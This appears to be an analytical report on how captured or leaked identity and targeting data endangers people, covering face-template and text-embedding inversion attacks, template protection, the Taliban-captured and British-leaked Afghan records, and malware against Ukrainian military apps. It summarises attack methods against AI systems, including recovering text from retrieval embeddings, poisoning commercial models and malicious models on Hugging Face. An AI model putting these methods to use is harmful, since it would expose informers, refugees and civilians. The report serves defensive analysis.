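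A rebuilt face might fool only the recogniser that the attacker trained against. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) therefore uses a different recogniser, f, to compare the rebuilt face x̂ with the real one x, and counts a success if:

f(x̂) · f(x) / (‖f(x̂)‖ ‖f(x)‖) ≥ τ

The left side is the cosine similarity of the two templates, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. In a similar check of the LBFTI inverter, a second recogniser matched 94% of its faces to other photographs of the same person. In a survey, 85% of participants found the inverter's faces more similar to the originals than those from competing methods, but this only ranks the methods and leaves it unclear how well people would recognise the faces.

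These attacks all assume that the attacker can run the recogniser that produced the templates. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *GMoE-FTI*. They trained five inverters on five types of recogniser, plus a model that estimates which type a template resembles and weights the inverters accordingly. On templates from six recognisers not used in training, 25–37% of the rebuilt faces matched the source photograph and 15–17% matched other photographs of the same person. Match rates for older attacks were close to the 0.1% expected by chance.

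An attacker may not need a template if a system gives out similarity scores. Kim and colleagues sent 100 pictures per person to Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, and used the scores to construct a new face. The service accepted this face as the target in 93% of cases, at the strict threshold Amazon recommends for police work. An enemy might use such a face to pass an automated gate as a particular soldier, but only if the gate reported scores to outsiders and its camera accepted a printed or displayed face. The researchers submitted image files rather than showing faces to a camera.

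### Recovering text from a search database

Language models that search an army's documents often rely on embeddings, which represent text much as face templates represent faces. An embedding is a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings have similar lists. When someone asks a question, the system computes the question's embedding and retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest. Those passages might come from intelligence reports that name informers.

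An attacker who steals the embeddings and can run the model that produced them can recover the text by repeated guessing. A second model proposes a passage, computes its embedding, compares this with the stolen one and corrects the guess. The goal is:

text* = the passage whose embedding E(text) is closest to the stolen embedding

In 2023, John Morris and colleagues at Cornell University used this method to recover 92% of 32-token passages (about 25 words each) word for word. They also recovered full names from medical notes. Longer passages are harder to recover because an embedding of the same size has to represent more text. Many search databases also store the original text next to each embedding, so a thief who copies both doesn't need to reconstruct anything.

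### Templates on a captured device

A captor might break or bypass the encryption on a scanner that holds 300 face templates and no photographs. If the scanner works offline, it must also contain the recogniser, because it has to compute templates from new faces. Having the recogniser makes the captor's attack easier than that of someone who steals only the templates, perhaps from a server.

The table applies the 2026 success rates to the 300 templates to estimate how many rebuilt faces would match a different photograph of the same person at a threshold of one in 1,000.

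| What the captor has | Test photographs | Success rate | Faces out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates and recogniser | LFW | 95% | 285 |
| Templates and recogniser | AgeDB (harder) | 33% | 99 |
| Templates only | LFW | 15–17% | 45–51 |

The second row is probably the best guide to a watchlist, whose photographs may be old or badly lit. But a match at this threshold would not identify anyone in a large population. If the captor compared one rebuilt face with the identity photographs of a million people, about 1,000 strangers would also match. The face would be more useful to someone with a short list of suspects, or to a neighbour who might recognise it.

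The captor also has an easier option than rebuilding faces. They can run their own photographs through the recogniser and compare the results directly with the captured templates, which avoids the errors of reconstruction and allows a stricter threshold. With a million identity photographs and a false match rate of one in a million:

300 templates × 1,000,000 photographs ÷ 1,000,000 = 300 false matches

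That is about one false match for each person on the list, few enough for an intelligence service to investigate. The captor could also point the scanner at people passing a checkpoint. Leaving photographs off the device therefore gives little protection to people the captor can already photograph. If the records include names and phone numbers, the captor can identify people without matching faces.

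Not every device is vulnerable in this way. The HIIDE matched only fingerprints and irises, which these experiments did not cover. A drone captured today is more likely to hold a model that recognizes tanks than to hold face templates.

No one has publicly documented any of these attacks, whether on models, templates or embeddings, against a fielded military system. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because armies rarely publish such losses and an enemy with stolen templates can rebuild the faces on its own computers without alerting anyone. Public records of attacks on civilian AI are also sparse. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found only ten incident reports on the website of one open database of AI vulnerabilities, and noted that many attacks go unreported.

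### Commercial models and the military attack surface

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that armies create new risks when they build on commercial foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Companies train these models on personal information scraped from the web or bought from data brokers. According to Khlaaf and colleagues, attackers can extract some of this information from a model's answers, without access to its weights (the numbers that define it). An enemy could use the extracted data, or the model itself, to find and target people.

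They add that commercial models are open to further attacks, such as data poisoning, because no one can trace all the data and human labour that went into them. They conclude that it may be necessary to insulate both military AI and personal data from commercial models.

The claim about extracting personal data is the weaker part of this argument. The strongest model inversion results of 2026 require a full copy of the model, so keeping the weights secret still helps. An enemy could also buy data on civilians from a broker, and it would be better organized than data extracted from a model. In one of the paper's examples, smart glasses identified strangers by using a face recognition service to find web pages about them and a language model to work out their names and jobs from those pages. This shows that a commercial model can help process personal data, which is a different danger from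 leaking its training data. The paper's main examples of targeting with personal data, Lavender and Gospel, are not foundation models, as Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge.

There is stronger evidence that commercial models give attackers more ways in. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The files exploited a flaw that lets an attacker run code on the computer that loads them. An army that downloads commercial models and software takes on this risk. But Smith and Ingram also point out that ordinary intrusion is often more practical than attacking a model mathematically, which may fail in real conditions.

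Building separate military models would solve only part of the problem. Khlaaf and colleagues accept that attackers could still extract data from such models by observing their answers. The consequences could be worse, because a model trained on intelligence reports may memorise secrets that were never on the web.

### Protected templates

Template protection changes what a system stores so that a stolen template is less useful. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026) lists three requirements from an international standard. An attacker should be unable to recover the original template or link one person's protected templates across systems, and the operator should be able to issue a new protected template after a leak.

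One simple method multiplies each template by a secret matrix R:

protected template = R × t

If R is a rotation, it preserves the distances between templates, so matching is as accurate as before. After a leak, the operator chooses a new R and converts the list. But an offline scanner needs R to convert each new face, so someone who captures the scanner and extracts R can reverse the protection.

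A fuzzy extractor avoids storing a secret by deriving a key from the face. It uses error correction so that two pictures of the same person produce the same key. The device stores the correction data and a hash of the key, a short code that is easy to compute from the key but impractical to reverse. This method usually reduces accuracy, because faces vary between pictures and the system can correct only a limited amount of variation.

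*Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) proposes a fuzzy extractor for faces and tests inversion attacks on several protection schemes. In one test, a classifier trained to identify 1,000 people from their protected templates was between 0.17% and 87% accurate, depending on the scheme. The 87% result suggests that some protected templates retain a lot of information about identity. These figures are not the schemes' normal recognition rates, because the schemes were not designed for classification.

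No protection of this kind can prevent someone who captures a working offline scanner from testing photographs on it, because the red light comes on for a listed person no matter who is using the scanner.

### Matching on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For two templates f and q, scaled to the same standard length, the similarity is:

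similarity = f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + … + f₅₁₂q₅₁₂

A server can compute this sum on encrypted templates, and only the holder of the key can read the result. A thief who breaks into the server can't read the data without also stealing the key. Rahimi and colleagues note that matching encrypted templates can be as accurate as matching unencrypted ones.

The main drawback is that searches are slower. Each comparison takes 512 multiplications, so comparing one face with 30 million others, roughly the number of records in the American ABIS database, would take about 15 billion. A modern processor can do that in seconds, but encrypted arithmetic can be thousands of times slower, so the same search could take hours. Engineers can recover some of the lost speed by packing many numbers into one encrypted block.

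Encryption also doesn't hide what an attacker can learn from the system's answers. Rahimi and colleagues reconstructed encrypted templates using only "accept" or "reject", without decrypting anything. The templates that a system accepts form a region around the stored one. Each point on the edge of this region gives the attacker an equation, and enough equations reveal the centre. The average number of attempts is about:

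1/FMR + P × d

FMR is the false match rate, P is the number of attempts needed to locate each edge point, and d is the length of the template. With a false match rate of one in 1,000, 20 attempts per point and 512 numbers:

1,000 + 20 × 512 = 11,240 attempts

The reconstruction was almost exact for 97.6% to 100% of templates, depending on the recogniser, the threshold and the photographs. Adding an image generator reduced the number of attempts to about 2,000. If the system returned similarity scores, about 50 were enough.

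*Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) also turns recovered templates into pictures of faces. In its hardest test, a different recogniser compared each picture with a different photograph of the person, and 25% to 80% of the pictures passed.

Rahimi and colleagues' attack assumes that the attacker has the recogniser and can submit any template, as often as they like. An operator can make the attack harder by accepting only scans from approved sensors and limiting how often anyone can query the same record. With these limits, encrypted matching suits a central database, or allies who want to check a suspect against each other's lists without revealing the lists. It protects an offline scanner much less, because the key would have to be on the device.

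### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects the people in a model's training data by limiting how much one record can affect the model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A training method M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

With a small ε, training without a given record would probably have produced much the same model, so the model can reveal little about that record. This guarantees a limit on membership inference. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the record was in the training data, access to the model can raise that estimate to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The limit is 52.5% for ε = 0.1 and 73% for ε = 1, but 99.97% for ε = 8.

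To train a model with differential privacy, engineers cap the influence of each example and add random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially for groups that are rare in the data. The privacy guarantee also weakens when one person has several records. If a man appears in ten photographs and the engineers protect each photograph separately, the bound on his privacy loss, ε, is ten times as large.

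Differential privacy works by limiting how much any one person's data can affect a system's output. It can protect the people whose photographs were used to train a face recogniser, but it cannot protect people on a watchlist, because adding someone to the list is supposed to change the system's response when that person appears.

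## The captured and leaked Afghan databases, 2021 to 2026

The best-documented case of wartime identity data reaching an enemy began in August 2021, when the Taliban took Kabul and captured handheld scanners and Afghan government databases. The records included names, so the Taliban had no need to reconstruct anyone's face. Six months later, the British Ministry of Defence leaked a spreadsheet of Afghans who had asked for its protection. Together, the captured records and the spreadsheet listed many of the people the Taliban had most reason to hunt. The only AI involved was the software that matched fingerprints, irises and faces, and none of the systems recommended targets.

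### What the Taliban captured

In August 2021, The Intercept, an American news site, reported that the Taliban had seized HIIDE scanners during their offensive. Its sources were an official at Joint Special Operations Command and three former members of the US military. The number seized is not publicly known.

One Army veteran told The Intercept that Pakistan's intelligence agency had the equipment to use the scanners' data, but that the Taliban did not. EFF, an American digital rights group, reported that others thought the scanners had limited value because they drew on remote databases.

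A HIIDE also carried records in its own memory, so the second view is only partly right. Two American officers explained in Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* that the US military was using two generations of the scanner when Kabul fell. The newer one relied more on the internet, but both stored profiles of local people who worked on American projects, including which US agency each person worked for.

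ABIS, the central database in the United States, had records of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan, but there is no public evidence that the Taliban ever got into it.

The Afghan state's own databases were mostly in Kabul. Human Rights Watch examined five of them in its inquiry, published in March 2022. It interviewed 12 Afghans who knew the systems (six of them judges), five foreign researchers, three UN staff and the two American officers. It also wrote to the governments, companies and international bodies that had paid for or built the systems, and got almost nothing back.

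The richest of the five was probably APPS, the pay system for the army and police. *The Independent Policy Review* (Rimmer, 2025), a British study of the later leak, gives its size as about half a million records with at least 40 fields each. A record named the person's relatives and two character witnesses, along with the witnesses' addresses and family ties. The database could therefore expose up to a million witnesses, although many village elders presumably vouched for several recruits.

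The table separates what the Taliban got from what they are known to have done with it.

| Records | Contents | Did the Taliban get them? | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIIDE scanners | Fingerprints, irises, photographs, employers | Yes | One detainee scanned, no match |
| Army and police pay system (APPS) | Biometrics, relatives, witnesses, addresses | Disputed | None established |
| Police biometric database (AABIS) | Biometrics of soldiers, police and suspects | Rimmer believes so; Human Rights Watch could not tell | None established |
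| National identity cards | Biometrics, job, religion, ethnicity | Rimmer believes so | None established |
| Intelligence agency payroll | Staff and their families | A former official says so | None established |
| Supreme Court payroll | Judges' biometrics, addresses and cars | Judges believe so | Suspected in house searches and one arrest |
| Ordinary staff records | Pay, pensions and service history | Yes | Arrests and killings in 2021 |

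### What they could open and what they used

Accounts of APPS conflict. A UN employee told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban, as the new government, had "unfettered access" to every government system. But technology officers at both ministries and a senior employee of the company that ran APPS all told a former government adviser that staff lost access a week before Kabul fell. They believed the Americans had taken the servers out of the country. Rimmer lists APPS among the data the Taliban inherited, but he relies on press reports from August 2021 and doesn't mention the adviser's account. That account is second-hand, but the adviser's sources would have noticed if staff had lost access.

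The Taliban also seem to have had trouble running at least one system. According to a person who had worked on it, the Taliban detained two senior employees of the company that maintained it to make the company continue, but the company refused. The Taliban may have wanted only routine maintenance, but they would have had less reason to detain the employees if they could already use the database.

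The clearest evidence that the Taliban used captured data concerns employment records, not biometrics. Human Rights Watch found that between August and October 2021 the Taliban used employment records left by the old government to identify former members of the security forces, whom they then arrested or executed. It documented 47 killings and disappearances in those months. A former military commander also reported seeing Taliban fighters at checkpoints compare people with lists of names and photographs.

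The best testimony about a biometric search comes from the same commander. The Taliban detained him for 12 days in November 2021, scanned his fingers and eyes with a HIIDE and told him they would kill him if it confirmed that he had been in the military. It found no match, and they let him go. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* rightly treats this as proof only of an attempt. The result may suggest that the Taliban lacked the army's data. A commander's biometrics should have been in that data, so a scanner loaded with it would probably have found a match, unless the scan was poor or his record was missing.

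The judges' evidence points the other way. Taliban members searched for one judge at her mother's home, and she said that only the Supreme Court's system contained that address. A detail that appears in a single database can reveal where a search began, but this evidence isn't conclusive, since a neighbour or relative could also have given the address away. Other judges passed on a message about a colleague in Bamiyan whom officials arrested at a passport office, supposedly after his fingerprints identified him as a judge.

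A Taliban commander, Nawazuddin Haqqani, claimed in August 2021 that his unit was using American scanners to search national databases for journalists and human rights workers. He had an interest in frightening these people, but his claim was plausible because the Taliban had done something similar before they took power. Journalists reported in 2016 and 2017 that fighters had stopped buses, scanned the passengers and killed those they identified as members of the security forces.

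### Scanners for sale online

In 2022, a German hackers' association, the Chaos Computer Club, tested how well military scanners protected their data. It bought six from an online auction site, four of a model called SEEK II and two of a later HIIDE. Its researchers, led by Matthias Marx, found the data easier to reach than they had expected. None of the storage was encrypted, and a standard password printed in the documentation was enough to get in, according to linus (2022), in *CCC captures U.S. military biometrics database*.

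One device held the names, fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of 2,632 people, mostly Afghans and Iraqis. Soldiers had last used it in mid-2012, somewhere between Kabul and Kandahar. The researchers also found biometric data on two American service members and the coordinates of places where the devices had been.

The finding suggests that the Taliban may not have needed a foreign intelligence agency to read a captured scanner. If the scanners they seized were set up like these, they needed only the password. Such data can also survive for years, since no one had wiped the device in the ten years after its last patrol.

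The club reported the problem to the manufacturer and to the German and American militaries. The Germans acknowledged receipt, the Americans referred the club to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer did nothing. Two and a half months later the club was able to order another scanner. According to Gizmodo, a Pentagon spokesman said the department could not confirm that the data was authentic and asked for the device to be sent to an Army base in Virginia.

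### The British spreadsheet

In February 2022, someone at the British Ministry of Defence emailed an Excel file to a trusted contact outside the government. The ministry was deciding which Afghans qualified for the Afghan Relocations and Assistance Policy (ARAP), which resettled people in the UK if they had worked with British forces. It no longer had access to Afghan employment records, so it needed outside help to check applicants' claims. The file seemed to cover about 150 applicants, but it also contained hidden data on more than 18,500 other applications, according to *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), the American advocacy group AfghanEvac's summary of a parliamentary inquiry.

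Hidden rows remain in a spreadsheet file, and anyone who opens it can make them visible with a few clicks. Copying the 150 visible rows into a new file would have prevented the leak. In guidance from June 2021, the British government had already told officials to check for hidden rows, columns and tabs before sharing a spreadsheet.

Published victim counts differ, partly because they measure different things. Rimmer gives 33,000 lines of data, which relate to about 18,800 applicants and members of their families. Hasrat (2026), in *UK Defence Committee blames MoD for leak of 25,000 afghans’ data*, gives about 25,000 applicants. The entries also varied in detail, and Rimmer, who examined the file, found that some barely contained enough to identify anyone. The ministry had turned down over 15,700 of the 18,800 applicants, so most of those exposed had not been promised resettlement.

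The ministry did not notice the leak for 18 months. On 14 August 2023 it learned that an anonymous user had posted the details of ten applicants on Facebook. The same user claimed to have all 33,000 lines.

The ministry had already exposed the email addresses of 245 applicants in September 2021, and the data protection regulator later fined it £350,000 for that and related breaches. The team ran its casework on spreadsheets until May 2022, when it got a purpose-built system. Even so, it reported 18 further security incidents between the leak and November 2023.

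### The court order and the cost

In September 2023 the government obtained a super-injunction, a court order that forbids people even to reveal that the order exists. The order was meant to give the ministry time to evacuate people before the Taliban heard about the file. A High Court judge ruled in May 2024 that it should end, but the Court of Appeal restored it the next month, and it lasted until 15 July 2025.

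Secrecy may have made the Taliban less likely to look for the file, but it kept the people listed in it from protecting themselves. On the day the order ended, the ministry advised them to hide their social media profiles and take similar precautions. Sara de Jong, a professor who helps run a charity for Afghan interpreters, said in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that such advice was no use after the fact. The ministry did not tell people which of their details it had leaked. Its telephone helpline was only in English, and the staff could not tell callers whether they were affected.

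Rafi Hottak, a former interpreter for British forces, told the committee that the ministry should have set up a secret channel to warn people. A message to thousands of people probably wouldn't have stayed secret, but the ministry could have sent all its applicants general security advice in 2023 without mentioning the leak.

Behind the court order, ministers created a secret scheme, the Afghan Response Route, for people in the file who did not qualify for ARAP but faced the greatest danger. In December 2023 they planned for about 200 applicants and their families. By October 2024, the plan covered about 3,000 applicants, or 24,000 people. The National Audit Office, which audits the British government, later recorded that 7,355 people were eligible because of the leak, at an estimated cost of £850 million:

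£850,000,000 ÷ 7,355 people ≈ £116,000 per person

The auditors did not trust this estimate, because the ministry had kept no separate accounts for the scheme. The estimate also leaves out legal costs and compensation, according to coverage of a second parliamentary inquiry by EIN, a British immigration law website. A larger figure of £5.7 billion covers all British resettlement of Afghans up to 2033, and most of that spending would have happened without the leak.

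In *Shifting heaven and earth?* (July 2026), the House of Commons Defence Committee called the leak "a foreseeable systemic failure", according to EIN's *Defence Committee examines Afghan data breach*, and blamed unsuitable tools, weak procedures and poor training. It accepted that a short period of secrecy may have been justified but found that the court order had displaced normal scrutiny for far too long. No individual appears to have been held to account. The ministry replied that the leak "should never have happened" and that it had improved its data protection, according to Markson's *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find* (2026).

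The danger has continued since the secret scheme closed in 2025. In June 2026, about 7,000 eligible people had still not reached the UK, and about 3,700 of them were thought to be in Afghanistan. Since April 2026, the government has expected them to reach a third country on their own within 12 months. In August, *Personal Data of Afghan Allies to Britain Leaked for 50th Time* (Rahmati, 2026) reported another leak, the fiftieth in five years.

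### The Rimmer review

The government ended the court order largely because of a review by Paul Rimmer, a former deputy chief of Defence Intelligence. The Ministry of Defence approached him in December 2024. Over the next few months he interviewed officials, UN staff, academics, activists, representatives of allied countries and some Afghans in the UK. He also read reports by human rights groups and looked through the leaked file, though not line by line.

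Rimmer concluded that the file was unlikely to be the "single, or definitive" reason for the Taliban to act against anyone. He reasoned that the Taliban already had large amounts of data from the old government, and that in close-knit communities neighbours usually knew who had worked for foreigners. He also judged that the Taliban had become more concerned with people who threatened them now than with those who had opposed them before 2021, and he found no clear evidence that they had the file.

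Rimmer cited a UN report of 800 human rights violations against former officials and soldiers between August 2021 and June 2023. He also wrote, in paragraph 49 of his review, that he could not rule out some additional threat if the Taliban obtained the file. Rawadari, an Afghan human rights group, recorded 91 extrajudicial killings of former government employees and their families in 2024, up from 83 the year before.

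Officials and judges relied heavily on his conclusion. When the court lifted the order, it cited his view that the Taliban probably already had the key information in the file (UK Judiciary, 2025). This doesn't mean the Taliban had the file itself. An official letter on the UK Parliament website calls the review a very significant reason for closing the secret scheme, though not the only one.

The weakest step in Rimmer's argument is the claim that the Taliban already had the data. De Jong and Hottak told the committee that the Afghan government never held staff records on the interpreters, drivers and mechanics whom the British employed directly. National identity records could confirm who a driver was, but not that he had worked for the British Army. The leaked file could show that he had. The data the Taliban already had would make the file more useful to them, because they could use that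 data to look up the people named in the file.

Local knowledge is a better reply, since people could easily notice a man who drove to a British base every day. But Hottak said that many Afghans had hidden their work even from close relatives. When the committee asked Rimmer about these groups in April 2026, he said he had neither the remit nor the capacity to study each one, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

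Secrecy also limited Rimmer's evidence, because some of the people he interviewed did not know about the leak and he could not ask them about it. Only one source, whom the committee calls Person A, told him that the Taliban were running a campaign of retribution. Person A, who helps Afghans with their applications, named a Taliban unit that supposedly hunted former special forces. Rimmer looked for corroboration, found none and accepted the majority view. That was reasonable given his evidence, but the majority view was less informative because some interviewees did not know about the leak.

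Some witnesses suspected that ministers wanted a reason to close an expensive scheme. Rimmer denied any pressure, and the committee judged his review coherent and independent. But the committee had heard more evidence of continuing attacks than he had, and it concluded that his review should not be the final assessment of the risk.

### What affected families reported

The main evidence on the other side is a survey by the charity Refugee Legal Support, de Jong and the criminologist Victoria Canning. They questioned 350 Afghans in Dari, Pashto and English, including 231 whom the ministry had notified that the leak affected them. University of York's *New research reveals human cost of Ministry of Defence Afghan data leak* (2025) gives these results for the 231:

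| Reported by respondents | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A relative or colleague killed as a direct result of the leak | 49 | 21% |
| Personal risks or threats to family, from house searches to extreme violence | 200 | 87% |
| Serious effects on their physical or mental health | 207 | 89% |

The survey reached people whom Rimmer's review largely missed, including some still in Afghanistan. It is good evidence that affected families live in fear and that many have suffered violence. It is much weaker evidence that the leak was the cause, because respondents who knew of a death could rarely know whether the killers had seen the leaked data.

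Interpreters and soldiers from the same unit know one another, so several respondents may have reported the same killing, and the figure of 49 also isn't a count of deaths. The 231 respondents are only about 1% of the applicants in the file, and people who have lost a relative may be more willing to answer the survey. The university's account doesn't explain how the researchers found their respondents, so the percentages cannot safely be applied to everyone in the file.

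The other 119 respondents might have provided a comparison. If people whom the ministry had not notified reported similar numbers of raids and killings, this would suggest that the leak made little difference. If they reported far fewer, the evidence that the leak contributed to the violence would be stronger, though still not conclusive.

### Why causation is hard to show

Everyone in the spreadsheet had applied because they said they were already in danger. Deaths among them therefore prove little unless investigators know how many would have died without the leak. Suppose that 5,000 people in the file were still in Afghanistan and that each had a one in 1,000 chance of being killed in a year anyway. (Both numbers are invented.) If the leak raised this risk by half:

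5,000 × 0.001 = 5 expected deaths without the leak

5,000 × 0.0015 = 7.5 expected deaths with it

Even without the leak, eight or more killings would occur by chance in about 13% of years. Someone who counted eight could therefore not tell whether the leak had contributed, even if it had raised the risk of murder by 50%, which would be a terrible effect.

House searches would be a better measure because they are more common. Investigators could compare people in the file with similar people who applied just after its last entry. They would have to interview both groups in the same way, preferably without telling the interviewers who was in the file.

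Individual cases are just as hard to trace to the leak. The Taliban might find a man through a payroll, a neighbour, his Facebook page or the leaked file, and often through several of these at once. Hottak said the Taliban had killed an interpreter's uncle in a raid on the family home, but he could not say whether the leak had led them there. David Williams, a journalist who had campaigned for the interpreters, said that people in the file had been punished since the leak, though he could not connect their punishment to it either.

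The Taliban also suppress evidence. According to Hottak, they have made families promise silence before returning a body. The British court order limited the evidence further, because people who did not know about the leak had no reason to record details that might have connected a raid to the file. The clearest proof would be a copy of the file in Taliban hands, or an interrogator who quoted an error found only in the file.

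Rimmer asked whether the file was likely to be the decisive reason for an attack, a demanding standard, whereas the survey recorded what families believed had caused their losses. Neither shows how much the file raised the risk. The increase may have been slight for a well-known commander and large for a driver whose work was secret.

### The case against collecting

Some critics argue that an enemy can't capture data that no one has collected. EFF points to the Berlin police, who kept files on over 12 million people in the early twentieth century. The Weimar police were fairly tolerant of gay people, but the Nazis inherited the files. The club that bought the scanners argues that no one can secure a biometric database permanently, so governments should never collect such data in bulk.

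Many Afghans had reached the same conclusion. Five of the six judges whom Human Rights Watch interviewed did not say they were judges when they registered for national identity cards. A deputy commander in the armed forces gave his profession as farmer. These false entries may have protected them, but would not help anyone whose fingerprints were also in the court's payroll records.

Aid agencies face a similar choice. People who need food can hardly refuse a scan. In Responsible Data's *How the use of biometrics in the humanitarian sector* (2022), Belkis Wille, the Human Rights Watch researcher who spoke about its inquiry, discusses the dangers of collecting biometrics from people in emergencies.

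### The military case for biometrics

The military argument for biometrics is that soldiers otherwise can't tell a bomb-maker with a false name from a labourer. One contractor told The Intercept that his team had processed thousands of local people a day and used the HIIDE to identify those who worked for the coalition. The Afghan government set up its police database to keep criminals and Taliban members out of its forces. Donors also wanted biometrics in the pay system because Afghan commanders had drawn wages for soldiers who did not exist.

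American auditors credited the programme with identifying roughly 3,000 known enemy combatants by 2011, the best figure in its favour. Some of them might have gone on to kill people, but the figure doesn't show how many attacks were prevented, and no one knows how many of these combatants ordinary police work would have caught. The Intercept also mentions that biometrics helped to identify Osama bin Laden in 2011, but checking one suspect's identity did not require the fingerprints of a million villagers.

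A narrower programme could have kept part of the benefit. A guard can check whether a job applicant is a known bomber by comparing the applicant's fingerprints with those on a wanted list, and then delete the scan. But a deleted scan cannot be matched with evidence found later. In the 2009 case the auditors described, soldiers connected a man to a piece of evidence only because they had kept his fingerprints for two years. An army that wants such matches has to keep records of people who seem innocent when it meets them. It can store these records in a distant database instead of on the scanners that go on patrol, since investigators can usually wait a day for an answer.

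### Leaving the record with the person

Another design stores the biometric template on a card carried by the person it identifies. The International Committee of the Red Cross chose this approach for aid recipients in its 2019 biometrics policy, under which it keeps no central database of their biometrics. When someone comes to collect aid, a reader compares their fingerprint with the template on their card and then discards the scan. The organisation can digitally sign the template so that the reader can detect a forged card without looking anything up.

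This kind of matching is also more accurate. At a threshold that accepts one stranger in 1,000, a thief with a stolen card has a 0.1% chance of passing. Searching a central list of 10,000 people at the same threshold would produce about ten false matches for every person scanned.

A captured reader would then reveal no one's identity, and an enemy would have to collect the cards one by one. But a card that admits its owner to a foreign base is dangerous to carry through a Taliban checkpoint. Its owner can at least destroy it, as many Afghans destroyed their papers in 2021. In *Written evidence submitted by Mohammad Rafi Hottak* to Parliament, Hottak (2025) recalls people burning documents and smashing phones as the Taliban entered Kabul.

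Cards cannot do everything an army wants. A wanted man won't carry one, so soldiers at a checkpoint still need a watchlist. Stopping someone from registering twice under different names is also difficult without a central record.

Another drawback affects the people whom the cards protect. Afghans who had burned their papers later had to prove to Britain that they had worked for it. The ministry wrongly refused hundreds of applications from the Triples, former members of two Afghan units that fought alongside British special forces, partly because officials had not checked the British government's own payment records. A review that ended in March 2026 overturned 884 refusals. The payment records were some of the best evidence that a Triple deserved protection, and they had not helped the Taliban find any of the Triples because they were not in Kabul. The case against collecting data is therefore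 strongest for data held within the enemy's reach, and much weaker for a small employment record that the foreign army keeps at home.

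## What an enemy gains from targeting data: Ukraine and Gaza, 2016 to 2026

The Taliban used Afghan records to find people after the war. Targeting data can also help an enemy during the fighting, if it arrives soon enough. In December 2016, the American security company CrowdStrike claimed that Russian malware in a phone app had helped to locate Ukrainian guns.

### The artillery app

Yaroslav Sherstuk, an officer in Ukraine's 55th Artillery Brigade, wrote an Android aiming calculator for crews of the D-30, a Soviet-designed howitzer. It contained no AI. According to CrowdStrike's *Danger Close* (2016), the app cut the time needed to process a target from minutes to under 15 seconds, and Sherstuk said it had about 9,000 users.

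CrowdStrike found a copy of the app that contained malware called X-Agent, which could read a phone's communications and approximate location. The company said Fancy Bear, a hacking group it tied to Russian military intelligence, had spread the infected copy on Ukrainian military forums from late 2014 to 2016. Its main evidence for the group's involvement was that the malware's encryption and control messages closely resembled those of Fancy Bear's Windows malware.

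CrowdStrike also reported that Ukraine had lost over 80% of its D-30s in two years, a higher share than for any other gun. The figure came from a Russian blogger who had used estimates by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). The institute told VOA's *Think Tank* that it had never attributed the drop in its estimates to combat. The drop came mostly from reassessing Ukraine's holdings and reassigning units to the airborne forces, and most of it predated the start of the war in 2014.

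In March 2017, CrowdStrike cut its estimate of the gun's losses from 80% to 15–20%, which excludes the guns of a naval infantry battalion that Russia captured in Crimea. It also deleted a statement that the malware may have contributed to the gun's high losses, according to VOA's *Cyber Firm Rewrites Part of Disputed Russian Hacking Report* (2017). CrowdStrike stood by its claim that Fancy Bear had put malware in the app. Its blog post now gives the lower figure at the top but still gives 80% further down.

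Ukraine's defence ministry said its losses were several times smaller than CrowdStrike had reported and had nothing to do with hacking. Sherstuk called the report "delusional", and an adviser to the army said soldiers would have spotted an infection. These denials are not strong evidence, because spyware is designed to escape notice and ministries rarely confirm such losses. Jeffrey Carr, a cyberwarfare consultant, objected more convincingly that people outside Russia had obtained X-Agent's source code, so finding the malware did not prove who had used it. But few other groups had a reason to spy on Ukrainian gunners, and the Associated Press's *The hackers' hit list* (2017) showed that the hackers behind the 2016 US election breach had also targeted Ukrainian officers' email.

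CrowdStrike's surviving claim is that an infected copy existed and could report roughly where a phone was. It is not publicly known how many crews installed it. CCDCOE's *Use of malware to track and target Ukrainian artillery units (2014-2016)* notes that Russian-backed forces still had to use drones to find a gun's exact position. If the phone's location was accurate to within a kilometre (an invented figure), the gun could be anywhere in a circle of this area:

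π × (1 km)² ≈ 3.1 km²

That is too large an area to shell blindly, but a drone can search it quickly. The malware could therefore have helped kill gun crews, although no one has publicly connected it to any destroyed gun. Even the corrected loss rate can't show whether it did without comparing crews who had the infected copy with crews who had a clean one.

### Phishing for Delta accounts

Delta is the Ukrainian military's shared online map. It combines reports of enemy forces from many sources and helps commanders coordinate their own troops. In 2022 it mainly shared data, but Ukraine has since added AI that finds vehicles in drone video. Anyone who logs in as a Ukrainian officer may be able to see which Russian units the Ukrainians have found.

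In December 2022, attackers used a defence ministry employee's hijacked email account to tell Delta users to update their security certificates. The attached PDF imitated reports from a police reconnaissance unit in Zaporizhzhia, according to Security Affairs. Links in the PDF led to a fake Delta site that delivered two malicious programs. SC Magazine reports that one, FateGrab, copied certain types of file from the victim's computer, while the other, StealDeal, took passwords and other data from web browsers.

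If a user's password was enough to log in to Delta, the attackers could have entered without breaking into its servers. There is no public evidence that they used a password to reach the map.

### Infamous Chisel

In August 2023, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said that hackers from Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit, had tried to get into the Ukrainian army's system for exchanging combat data. The hackers used tablets that Russian troops had captured on the battlefield, and the SBU found nearly ten pieces of malware designed to extract data from the system. According to The Record's *Ukraine says it thwarted attempt to breach military tablets*, the hackers wanted to use the tablets to infect other connected devices.

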